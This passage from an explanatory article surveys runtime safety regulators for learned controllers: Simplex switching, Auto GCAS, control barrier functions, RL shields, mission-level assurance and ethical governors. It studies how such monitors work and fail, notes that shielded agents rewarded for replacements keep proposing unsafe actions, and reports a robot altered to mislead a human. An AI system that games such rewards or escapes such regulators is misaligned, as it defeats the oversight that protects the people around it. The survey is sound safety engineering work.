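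Over 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip through the neural network took 3.976 ms, just within the 4 ms control cycle. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires the module to predict the state one step ahead, but they left this prediction out because computing resources were limited. In the braking example, leaving it out would mean switching at 40 m instead of 43.2 m. They argue that the omission did no harm because their estimate of the recoverable region is much smaller than the real one, and the problem never arose in extensive experiments. Relying on that margin is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but they did not know exactly how large it was.

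In their other test, a small rover drove down a corridor. As it approached an obstacle, the safe domain limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the module triggered a stop within 100 ms. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover still finished the course without colliding.

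The researchers kept the zones at the rover's sides narrow because wider ones would have triggered many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres across. They justify this partly by the neural network's normal speed limit of 1 m/s, so the safety argument partly depends on the learned component. The simulated attack suggests there is some safety margin, however.

### Auto GCAS: the field record

Some of the best evidence from real operations comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona in 2016. Its fallback is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre started now, and takes over if that path comes within a safety buffer around the terrain on its digital map. It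 returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot indicated that a single false activation would probably lead them to do so.

The designers therefore needed a precise definition of a nuisance, and they based it on the time left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An activation with less time than that remaining does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have reacted. The system therefore has to act within those last 1.5 seconds to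 avoid both a nuisance and a crash.

To "do no harm", the system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. If it acted on faulty navigation data, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

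The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) also reports 11 F-16s saved, but quotes a claim that 15 people are alive because of the system. Some F-16s have two seats, so survivors can outnumber aircraft, but 12 and 15 cannot both be right if they refer to the same 11 aircraft. The laboratory's figure is safer to use.

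Before deployment, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those tests resembled real emergencies, they imply a failure rate below about 0.18% per recovery, at 95% confidence. The laboratory makes a weaker claim about the system in service, that it can prevent 98% of deaths in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such accidents cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, so if the claim is right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of the total. The list of saves cannot confirm this because it leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent.

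Still, in each save the regulator worked on a real aircraft in an emergency, and its use has spread to other services and aircraft. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing it on two more types.

However, the problem Auto GCAS solves is unusually easy, because the ground does not move, a map shows where it is, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Even so, a climb could put the aircraft in another's path. The Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners have developed a separate system to prevent midair collisions and, as Weber (2024) describes in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, combined it with Auto GCAS. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a combined system can account for both dangers and choose a better escape than either system would alone.

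### Is stopping safe?

Stopping seems to be an even simpler fallback for a road vehicle. Mehmood and colleagues suggest, for example, that a car could steer to the side of the road and stop. Two incidents in San Francisco show that whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is and what has just happened.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. They found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had therefore tried to move out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. In its recall notice to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, it acknowledged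 that after certain collisions a car might pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

Cruise's early accounts of the accident are unreliable because they left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for submitting incomplete crash reports to the authority. The later accounts agree that the car moved because its software chose the wrong response to a collision.

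Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor bump, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. It was disastrous here because a person was under the car. A proof that the manoeuvre avoids every obstacle around the vehicle would not have helped. The fallback itself relied on software to identify what the car had hit and where that person was, and the software got this wrong.

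When a power cut left many of San Francisco's traffic lights dark on 20 December 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service. The company explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding. By Waymo's count, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting.

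This is the company's own account, and its count of successful crossings does not show how many cars got stuck or for how long. The explanation is plausible, though, because even a small overload can create a long queue. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 employees each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 100 a minute. If 150 requests arrive each minute, 500 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait five minutes. Any fallback that depends on human help has a similar limit on how many requests it can handle. A safety analysis of one car would not reveal this problem, since one car waiting half a minute at a junction does little harm.

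Neither always stopping nor always clearing the road would have been right in both incidents. In the braking example, *R* includes every state in which the car can stop before the obstacle, because the only harm considered is a collision with it. If the envelope also requires the car to clear a junction within ten seconds when a fire engine approaches, a car that stops there and cannot leave is outside *R*, even though it has hit nothing. The fallback must therefore be able to drive away, which means finding a gap in traffic and checking for pedestrians. This requires much of the perception and judgement that engineers could not verify in the learned component.

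Waymo said that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and that it would revise its confirmation procedures, which dated from its early deployment. These changes should reduce the harm from stopping, but they do so by letting the driving software proceed in more cases where a person would previously have checked its decision.

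## Regulators that correct each action

A switching regulator can only leave the learned component in control or take control away. But many dangerous proposals are only slightly wrong. If the component proposes to hold the car's speed when gentle braking would be enough to keep the car safe, a regulator could substitute gentle braking and change nothing else. Regulators that correct each action work out which actions are safe in the current state and replace an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe one. Hobbs and colleagues list these smooth, small corrections among the reasons runtime assurance is becoming more popular.

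Engineers use control barrier functions to correct continuous actions such as braking and steering, and shields when the component chooses from a short list of actions.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function *h*(*x*) assigns each state a number that is positive inside the set that the regulator protects, zero on its boundary and negative outside. One example is the car's distance to spare after a full stop, *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*, for which the protected set is *R*. Barrier-based Simplex uses a barrier function only to decide when to switch, but a filter uses it to decide how far to change each action.

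The filter permits an action if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The distance to spare may shrink, but the less there is, the more slowly it may shrink. *h* therefore stays at or above *h*(0)e^(−*γt*), which never reaches zero, and the system never leaves *R*.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues explain in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) why the condition takes this form. A theorem from the 1940s requires only that *h* does not decrease at the boundary, which gives a controller no guidance until the system reaches it. Some later methods did not let *h* decrease anywhere, which is much too strict because the car would have to brake fully however far away the obstacle was.

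Among the permitted actions, the filter chooses the one closest to the proposal *p*. It solves

minimise ½‖*a* − *p*‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*.

If the equations of motion are linear in the action, as Ames and colleagues assume, this is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. With a single condition and no limits on the action, a formula gives the answer directly.

In the braking example, let *a* be the car's acceleration, so that braking is negative. The distance falls at a rate *v* and the speed changes at a rate *a*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*b*. The condition then becomes

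*a* ≤ *b*(*γh*/*v* − 1).

Suppose the car is 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, with *b* = 5 m/s² and *γ* = 0.5 per second. It needs 40 m to stop, so *h* is 20 m and the limit is

5 × (0.5 × 20/20 − 1) = −2.5 m/s².

The car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the learned component commands braking at 3 m/s², the filter passes the command unchanged. If it commands constant speed, the filter substitutes braking at 2.5 m/s². If the component keeps commanding constant speed, the braking increases to about 3.9 m/s² and then eases as the car comes to rest. A switch that checks every 0.1 s would not intervene until 43.2 m, and would then brake at the full 5 m/s².

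The disadvantage of this gentler braking is that it starts earlier. A car holding 20 m/s reaches the filter's limit 80 m from the obstacle. Whatever speed the car holds, the filter starts to slow it 1/*γ* seconds (2 seconds in this example) before the last moment at which full braking would still work. With *γ* = 2, this lead time would be half a second, and the car could hold its speed until it was 50 m away. A very large *γ* makes the filter behave almost like a switch. To meet the 1.5-second nuisance limit of Auto GCAS, a filter would need a *γ* of at least 0.67.

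A sensor error or a gust of wind may still push the system out of the protected set. Then *h* is negative, and the condition requires it to rise, which brings the system back. Ames and colleagues consider this recovery useful in practice. In the braking example, it works only if the brakes can exceed *b*, because the formula gives a deceleration greater than *b* when *h* is negative.

Ames and colleagues describe several kinds of robot that use barrier functions. In simulation, a two-legged robot walked across stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres would cause a fall. Two barrier functions confined its swinging foot to a path that ended on the next stone. In an experiment, barrier functions kept a small wheeled robot in its lane and at a safe following distance.

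### Finding a suitable *h*

The obvious choice for the car, *h* = *d*, fails because the rate of change of *d* is −*v*. This does not contain *a*, so the condition places no limit on the action. Ames and colleagues describe a variant for such cases that also uses the second derivative of *h*. If both of its constants are 0.5 per second, the variant gives *a* ≤ 0.25*d* − *v* for the car. At 45 m and 20 m/s, the car would have to brake at 8.75 m/s² or more, which its brakes cannot deliver, even though full braking would stop it within 40 m. Engineers therefore have to check separately that the machinery can carry out the required action.

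One way to account for these limits is to start from a fallback manoeuvre. Engineers choose a quantity they want to keep positive, such as the distance to the obstacle, and define *h* as the lowest value it would reach if the manoeuvre began now. For full braking, that value is *d* − *v*²/2*b*, which is the *h* used above. Ames and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the manoeuvre always satisfies the filter's condition within the protected set, so the filter always has at least one permitted action there. The filter therefore depends on a good fallback even if it never carries out the whole manoeuvre.

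Two hazards together can leave no permitted action, even if the barrier function for each would work on its own. For example, the obstacle ahead might require braking at 2.5 m/s² or more, while a lorry close behind makes anything above 2 m/s² unsafe. The engineers then need a single *h* that covers both hazards, or a rule about which one takes priority.

Most systems have no simple formula for *h*. The regulator can simulate the fallback in every cycle, but it must also estimate how *h* changes with each state variable, and Ames and colleagues warn that this becomes computationally challenging as the number of variables grows. Engineers can also search in advance for a polynomial that meets the conditions, but the resulting set may be smaller than necessary.

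### Learned certificates

Some researchers train a neural network to serve as *h*. This can produce a function for systems too complex to analyse by hand, but the safety argument then depends on a learned component that someone has to verify.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a satellite approaching another in orbit. Its state has six variables, three for position and three for velocity. A simple way to verify *h* is to check it on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, this takes 10,000 checks for the braking example and a trillion for the satellite. Better methods also become slow as the network grows. A recent verification tool took 50 seconds to verify a network with two layers of eight neurons and about four minutes for one with four such layers. It had not finished after two hours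 on a network with eight layers of sixteen neurons.

Henzinger and colleagues instead check the network while the system runs. In each cycle, their monitor works out which states the satellite could reach within a set time and verifies *h* only for those states. The checks took less than 16 ms on average, and the controller issued a command every 100 ms.

The monitor was also tested on a network that the verification tool had already found to be faulty. It detected violations in only 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 runs when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A faulty certificate can therefore hold for some time in every state the system reaches.

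The method is promising, but its proof requires every check to finish on time, and the reported figures are averages, which don't show whether every check does. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer near the edge of the certified region, and that a warning there may come too late. Even with a learned certificate, the system still needs a trustworthy fallback that responds safely to warnings.

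### Computation delay

The proof for a control barrier function assumes that the filter adjusts the action continuously. A computer needs time to calculate each action, and the previous action stays in force until it finishes. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) gives an example in which a new action takes 20 ms to compute and verify, but the current one is certified for only another 19 ms. A regulator that checks only whether the current action is safe now will start the calculation too late. In the braking example, a car holding 20 m/s reduces *h* by 38 cm in 19 ms.

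Malik's solution is to convert *h* into time. If *h* falls no faster than some known rate *α*(*h*), the current action remains safe for at least

∫₀^*h* d*s*/*α*(*s*)

seconds. Engineers can work out this integral in advance. In Malik's simulation of one car following another, it comes to (√(16 + 16*h*) − 4)/8, so a margin of 10 m lasts at least 1.2 seconds. The regulator requests a new action when the time left falls to the longest possible computing time plus two sampling intervals.

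Malik compared this rule with two others that triggered only when the gap between the cars shrank to a fixed distance. Both broke the safety limit in every setting, while Malik's rule never did. A method that simulated the cars' motion at every check was equally safe, but each check took 121 microseconds, compared with 2 for Malik's rule. But these results are only weak evidence that the changeover between actions works, because in most settings Malik's rule never had to request a new action.

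### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a component called an agent learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. Some of the errors could be dangerous, so a regulator is useful during training as well as afterwards.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct such a regulator before training begins:

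1. They write the safety rule in temporal logic.
2. They make a simplified model of the environment, with a finite number of states, that specifies what could happen after each action.
3. They combine the rule and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule.
4. They find all the states from which the agent can avoid losing whatever the environment does. These are the winning states.
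5. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome is a winning state.

The winning states are the game's version of *R*. Suppose a robot moves along a row of five cells. Cell 5 is a pit, and the rule is □(not in cell 5). The robot can move one cell left, stay, or move one cell right. Cell 3 has a conveyor belt that sometimes carries the robot one extra cell to the right, and the model does not specify when. Cell 4 has a fast belt that always carries it two extra cells to the right.

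| Robot's cell | Left leads to | Stay leads to | Right leads to | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (wall) | 1 | 2 | all |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | all |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 | left |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | none |

A robot in cell 4 has not broken the rule yet, but every action takes it into the pit, so cell 4 is a losing state. In cell 3, staying put might lead to cell 4, so the shield blocks it. Moving left from cell 3 always leads to cell 2 or 3. Cells 1, 2 and 3 are therefore the winning states. During operation, the shield only has to look up the robot's cell in the table.

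In a larger example from Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and up to two litres a second may flow in. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game for this problem has 602 states.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. When the shield replaces an action, the trainer can penalise the unsafe proposal or give it the reward that the replacement earned. If the proposal gets the replacement's reward, the agent has no reason to stop making unsafe proposals, and even penalties do not guarantee that it will stop. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield in place after training.

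### What shields do to learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task. Where they report computation times, no shield took more than about two seconds. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions without hitting walls. It also had to avoid a moving opponent in one grid and avoid lingering on bombs in the other. Only the unshielded agents incurred penalties for breaking the rules, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster, partly because an agent could learn from several actions at once when the shield corrected it. In the grid with the opponent, however, the only version that found the best path was one where the agent ranked three actions, the shield carried out the first safe one, and unsafe proposals incurred no penalty.

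A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed when it had a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's score.

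More recent results are similar. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents learning to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. The shields blocked actions according to a risk threshold of 1% or 0.1%. On average over five runs, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training with few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training, so its reward alone would have been a misleading measure of its safety.

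These are all small simulated worlds, and the number of states grows very quickly with each added opponent. If a robot and one opponent can each be in any of the 135 cells of a 15-by-9 grid, there are 18,225 combinations of positions. With three opponents there are about 332 million. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reports that splitting the problem into connected parts and computing their shields in parallel is more efficient and leaves the shields just as effective. This should help most when the parts rarely interact. If the robot can meet any opponent anywhere, the problem is much harder to split.

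A simplified model can also have fewer states, because it only has to include the details that affect the rule. For example, the water tank model leaves out the heater's energy use, even though the agent's whole task is to minimise it.

### When the model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of shielding is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable, because if the safety of an action depends on the state, the regulator needs some way to tell which actions are safe in which states.

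In their construction, the shield permits every action once the environment does something that the model rules out. They score such an event as a win for the agent, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In the row of cells, suppose that the robot tries to stay put in cell 2, but a belt nobody knew about carries it to cell 4. The shield would stop protecting the robot as soon as the model proved wrong. A safer design would treat the event as an alarm and switch to a fallback controller, although this would not save a robot that was already in cell 4.

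A barrier function can fail less visibly. On the wet road, the car needs 67 m to stop from 20 m/s. When it is 60 m away, it is already outside *R*, but a filter still set for a dry road would require only gentle braking at 2.5 m/s². Gradual correction makes this error worse, because the car uses up the remaining distance without braking fully.

### Safe actions and failed missions

A correction can be safe and still prevent the system from finishing its task. Suppose the robot in the row of cells has to return to a charger in cell 1. The shield lets it enter cell 3, because the robot can stay out of the pit there by always moving left. But if the belt in cell 3 never stops, the robot will remain in that cell indefinitely and never reach the charger.

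Barrier functions can cause the same problem. If the obstacle is a parked van and the learned component keeps proposing to drive straight on, the filter will stop the car behind it. Changing lanes might be safe and let the car continue, but it changes the proposed action more than braking does. Because the filter makes the smallest correction at each moment, its corrections together can prevent the car from completing its journey.

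Adding "the robot eventually reaches its charger" to the rules does not solve this, because a monitor can never detect a violation of that rule from the robot's past movements alone. A robot that has not reached its charger after a week might still reach it tomorrow. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) restricts its regulator to rules that a system can break within a finite time. To guarantee that the robot arrives, engineers would essentially have to design a controller for the whole task, which is the work they wanted to leave to the learned component. A deadline or a limited supply of fuel makes the problem more manageable, because the regulator can check whether the system has enough time or fuel left to finish.

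Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, use this approach for a simulated car. The car must pass required checkpoints and reach a goal without entering restricted areas or exceeding a fuel budget. Before the car carries out a high-level command, the regulator predicts the command's effects several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to a collision or the edge of the road, or could no longer complete the mission. It then switches to a fallback that slows the car and keeps it in its lane, instead of searching for the nearest acceptable command.

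The researchers added faults to the commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, crossing a restricted area or wasting too much time. They ran each of six designs 108 times, varying the traffic, routes and faults.

| Regulator | Missions completed | Detection of infeasible missions | Restricted-area violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Checks the mission's current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
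| Predicts driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% |
| Standard collision-avoidance method (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 41% |
| Simplex for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Predicts driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The zeros for the three regulators that consider only driving safety are unsurprising, since those regulators had no information about the mission. The regulator that checked the mission's current state detected many problems, but the car completed no more missions with it than with no regulator, because it often acted too late. Looking ahead increased completion. With the full regulator, the car completed 52% of missions when the regulator predicted one step ahead and 72% when it predicted four. Predicting more than four steps ahead helped little. Each check took only 0.08 ms.

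In a smaller test, a neural network already trained for highway driving supplied the commands. It completed 28% of 36 missions alone, 25% with Simplex and 75% with the mission-level regulator. The improvement is too large to be due to chance in either test. However, the 108 runs used only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so they are less varied than one might expect from so many.

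Tsai and Hariri also measured how often the regulator rejected commands that would have worked. With no faults present, it rejected between 1% and 11% of them, depending on how far ahead it looked. These figures are rough, since the success rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per setting.

The regulator still failed in more than a quarter of the main runs. In all 30 failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed, it had already activated the fallback. Of these failures, 24 involved a failure of driving safety, 21 occurred in dense traffic, and only nine involved late or missing detection of the mission problem. There was no proof that slowing down and keeping to the lane would be safe from the states in which the regulator took over, so premise 2 did not hold. Tsai and Hariri propose adding stronger recovery control and the ability to replan the mission.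 These additions would address the failures they found, but would make the fallback much more complex, and harder to verify, than one that only slows the car.

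## Regulators that enforce ethical and legal rules

The regulators described so far enforce limits on quantities such as distance, speed and fuel. A regulator can enforce a law or an ethical rule in much the same way if engineers can express the rule as a condition the regulator can check. Arkin's ethical governor was an early attempt to do this for the laws of war.

### The ethical governor

The governor sits between a weapon's actuators and the software that controls its behaviour. When the software proposes an attack, the governor can approve it, change the weapon or the release point, or block it.

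The governor keeps each rule as a record. The record states whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, whether it is active on the current mission and which legal principle it belongs to. It also contains a short and a full description for human readers. The last field is the rule's logical form, which the governor evaluates. For the ban on attacking cultural property, this is

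TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark,

where "discriminated" means that the system has identified the target with enough certainty. In one simulation, this rule stopped an unmanned aircraft from attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral, because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark.

The design stores rules from the laws of war in long-term memory and requires "two-key" permission to change them. It stores the rules of engagement, which are orders about the use of force on a particular mission, in short-term memory.

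In each cycle, the governor converts data from the sensors and the mission plan into statements such as "target within kill zone". It then decides in three stages:

1. If the condition of any prohibition is true, it blocks the attack.
2. If no obligation's condition is true, it also blocks the attack. Legal permission alone is not enough.
3. Otherwise, it looks for a weapon and a release position that keep collateral damage acceptable, and blocks the attack if there are none.

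In the third stage, the governor begins with the most effective weapon. It tries every position from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards those that would break a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and damage to buildings for the rest. It then checks the least harmful position against a table that limits collateral damage according to the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The table allows no damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If the estimated damage exceeds the limit, the governor tries the next most effective weapon.

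### One decision, step by step

In another simulation, an aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs found a small enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The military necessity was 2.

The control software proposed an attack, as Arkin's team had set it to do for every identified enemy. The governor found that the convoy was in a permitted zone, that no prohibition applied, and that its orders obliged it to engage enemy convoys. It therefore began its search with the bomb, which the team had given a 90% chance of destroying the convoy. It rejected positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and found one that would damage neither. It approved the attack from there, although the bomb might kill people in the taxi.

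The governor's search stops at the first acceptable weapon, so it minimised harm only among the positions for the bomb. The assumed danger radius for civilians was 20 feet for a missile and 2,000 feet for the bomb, so a missile might have spared the taxi. Each missile had a 20% chance of success, but four independent shots would have had a 59% chance of at least one success. Whether that chance is high enough to justify sparing the taxi is a moral question, which the order of the search settles even if nobody considers it.

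The demonstrations were simulated, with hypothetical figures for the weapons and for acceptable damage. The aircraft identified its targets correctly in both scenarios, and Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification in war was a major assumption. The demonstrations show that the logic can reach the intended decision from correct information. They did not test real sensors, a real aircraft or the governor's response to a mistaken identification.

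### Overrides and the responsibility advisor

A person may also want to override the governor. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a "responsibility advisor" that makes people accept responsibility explicitly, both before a mission and when they override a decision.

Before a mission, the advisor checks the operator's identity and training. It then presents every obligation to use force, one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept each one. It also presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

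During the mission, an operator can immediately cancel the governor's permission to fire. To reverse a refusal, the operator must first acknowledge each rule that the attack would break, and then two people must authorise the reversal, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the option to reverse a refusal, so that the system can err only towards not firing.

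The proposed override logic has a flaw. An override uses an "exclusive or" function to reverse whatever the governor decides. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a convoy and the operator cancels it. The convoy then moves next to a hospital, so the governor changes its decision to a refusal. If the override is still active, it reverses the refusal, and the operator's emergency stop becomes permission to fire. Separate commands for "stop" and "fire anyway" would avoid this.

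In a small test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for two missions. Arkin and colleagues left the question of whether such advice makes people follow the laws of war more closely to further experiments.

### The dispute over responsibility

The advisor was partly a reply to critics of autonomous weapons. According to Arkin and colleagues, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for any war crime, and that blaming the commanding officer for a fully autonomous robot's actions would be unjust to both the officer and the victims. Andreas Matthias argues that people cannot fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they cannot predict.

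Arkin and colleagues reply that responsibility lies with the people who design, deploy and command the robot, and that the advisor makes this explicit. They add that people can inspect the governor's rules, and that only the ethical adaptor changes them, between missions and with an explanation to the operator. They also see a moral advantage in robots because a robot has no need to put its own survival above that of civilians, whom a soldier may kill in self-defence.

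In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) report that critics answer such promises by arguing that unmanned weapons make it feasible to carry out missions that commanders would otherwise not attempt, and so can kill civilians who would have survived. The critics also maintain that no commander, operator or manufacturer can be held criminally liable if a fully autonomous machine makes the decision.

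The last claim seems too sweeping, since a commander who knowingly sends an unreliable weapon into a town has made their own decision. But the advisor only records who accepted responsibility, which doesn't resolve Sparrow's objection that holding them responsible would be unfair. An operator can approve attacks on convoys without foreseeing that the system might mistake a line of school buses for one. Arkin and colleagues explicitly exclude learning robots when they argue that people can inspect a robot's beliefs. If a neural network identifies the targets, people can still inspect the governor's rules but not the source of its evidence, so Matthias's objection remains.

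### Scoring simulated outcomes

The governor judges attacks that other software proposes, so it cannot prevent harm caused by the robot doing nothing. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested an "Ethical Layer" that generates its own options and can therefore prevent such harm.

They used two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. The "human" walked towards one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot knew, and about once a second it considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. For each one it predicted where both robots would end up and gave the human's position a score,

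*q* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))),

where *d* is the distance in metres from the wrong button. A human at the wrong button scores 0.08, and one a metre away scores over 0.99. The layer carried out the action with the highest score if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2. When the human headed for the wrong button, the robot pointed to the right one. Otherwise it did not interfere.

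Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code. When the layer scored the robot's own position instead of the human's, the robot went to the correct button itself and ignored the human. When the layer used the negative of the human's score, the robot directed the human to the wrong button. The layer used the same predictions in all three cases, so the line that defines a good outcome needs at least as much protection as the rest of the regulator. Vanderelst and Winfield consider checking the robot's rules against a secure server, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer. They conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation.

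Prediction was unusually easy in the experiment because the layer always predicted that the human would go where the robot pointed, and the robot playing the human did so. A real person might misunderstand the gesture or distrust the robot, and the layer would then score outcomes that never happen.

### Yes-or-no checks for underwater vehicles

Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in California doubt that military robots need anything resembling human moral judgement. They designed ethical checks that fit into the ordinary orders for an underwater vehicle.

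A mission in their system is a series of tasks, each of which can succeed or fail, and each outcome determines the next task. In their main example, the vehicle searches one area, takes a sample there, searches a second area, meets another vehicle and returns. An ethical constraint, such as staying out of a hazardous area, is a yes-or-no question that applies before and during a task. If the answer shows a violation, the task counts as failed and the mission moves to the task specified for failure. In more ambiguous cases, such as when an enemy submarine flees into a marine reserve that the vehicle may not enter, the vehicle can return to base or ask a human commander.

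People can test such a mission exhaustively before the vehicle leaves. The example has only 18 possible sequences of success and failure, including the return journey, and treating an ethical violation as an ordinary failure adds no new sequences. A commander can read all 18 and reasonably accept responsibility for the orders. This is a better basis for accountability than approving general rules for situations nobody has worked through.

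In the tests of the ethical checks, a person typed in the answer each time the program prompted for whether ethical execution was possible. The tests therefore cover how the vehicle acts on the answer, but not how it finds the answer. Finding the answer is easier underwater, since charts show most fixed structures and there are few civilians. Brutzman and colleagues cite this as an advantage, so success there would be little evidence that a vehicle could do the same in a city.

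### Rule languages and conflicting rules

More recent work gives lawyers, ethicists and engineers a common language for writing rules. SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, have the form "when this happens, do that, unless...". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a care robot that must open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it must refuse and explain why. If the user is highly distressed, a further exception requires the robot to open them anyway.

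Earlier formalisations treated "unless" as "or", which makes a rule with two exceptions ambiguous. Let *p* mean that the curtains open, *q* that the user is undressed and *r* that the user is highly distressed. The rule could mean "*p* or *q* or *r*", or it could mean "(*p* or *q*) and (*p* or *r*)". If the user is undressed but calm and the curtains stay closed, the robot has obeyed the first version but broken the second.

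Newer versions avoid this by specifying the order in which the robot checks the exceptions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine main and supplementary rules for a robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. One of them says that when a patient is not exercising, the robot should show the next exercise after a minute, with three exceptions:

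- unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage them;
- unless it has already encouraged them, in which case ask for their input on a screen;
- unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

In the program that enforces this rule, each exception takes effect only if all the earlier ones also apply. The robot would therefore show the next exercise to a patient who completes every repetition and then feels ill. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary software. This is safe only if someone verifies that the software handles those problems.

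*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar language in which the outermost applicable exception appears to take priority. Under that reading, the robot would alert the nurse. A formal language makes a rule precise, but people who approve its ordinary English version may not know which formal rule they have approved.

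Calinescu and colleagues also show how software can find conflicts between rules. Two of the rules for their home-care robot are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

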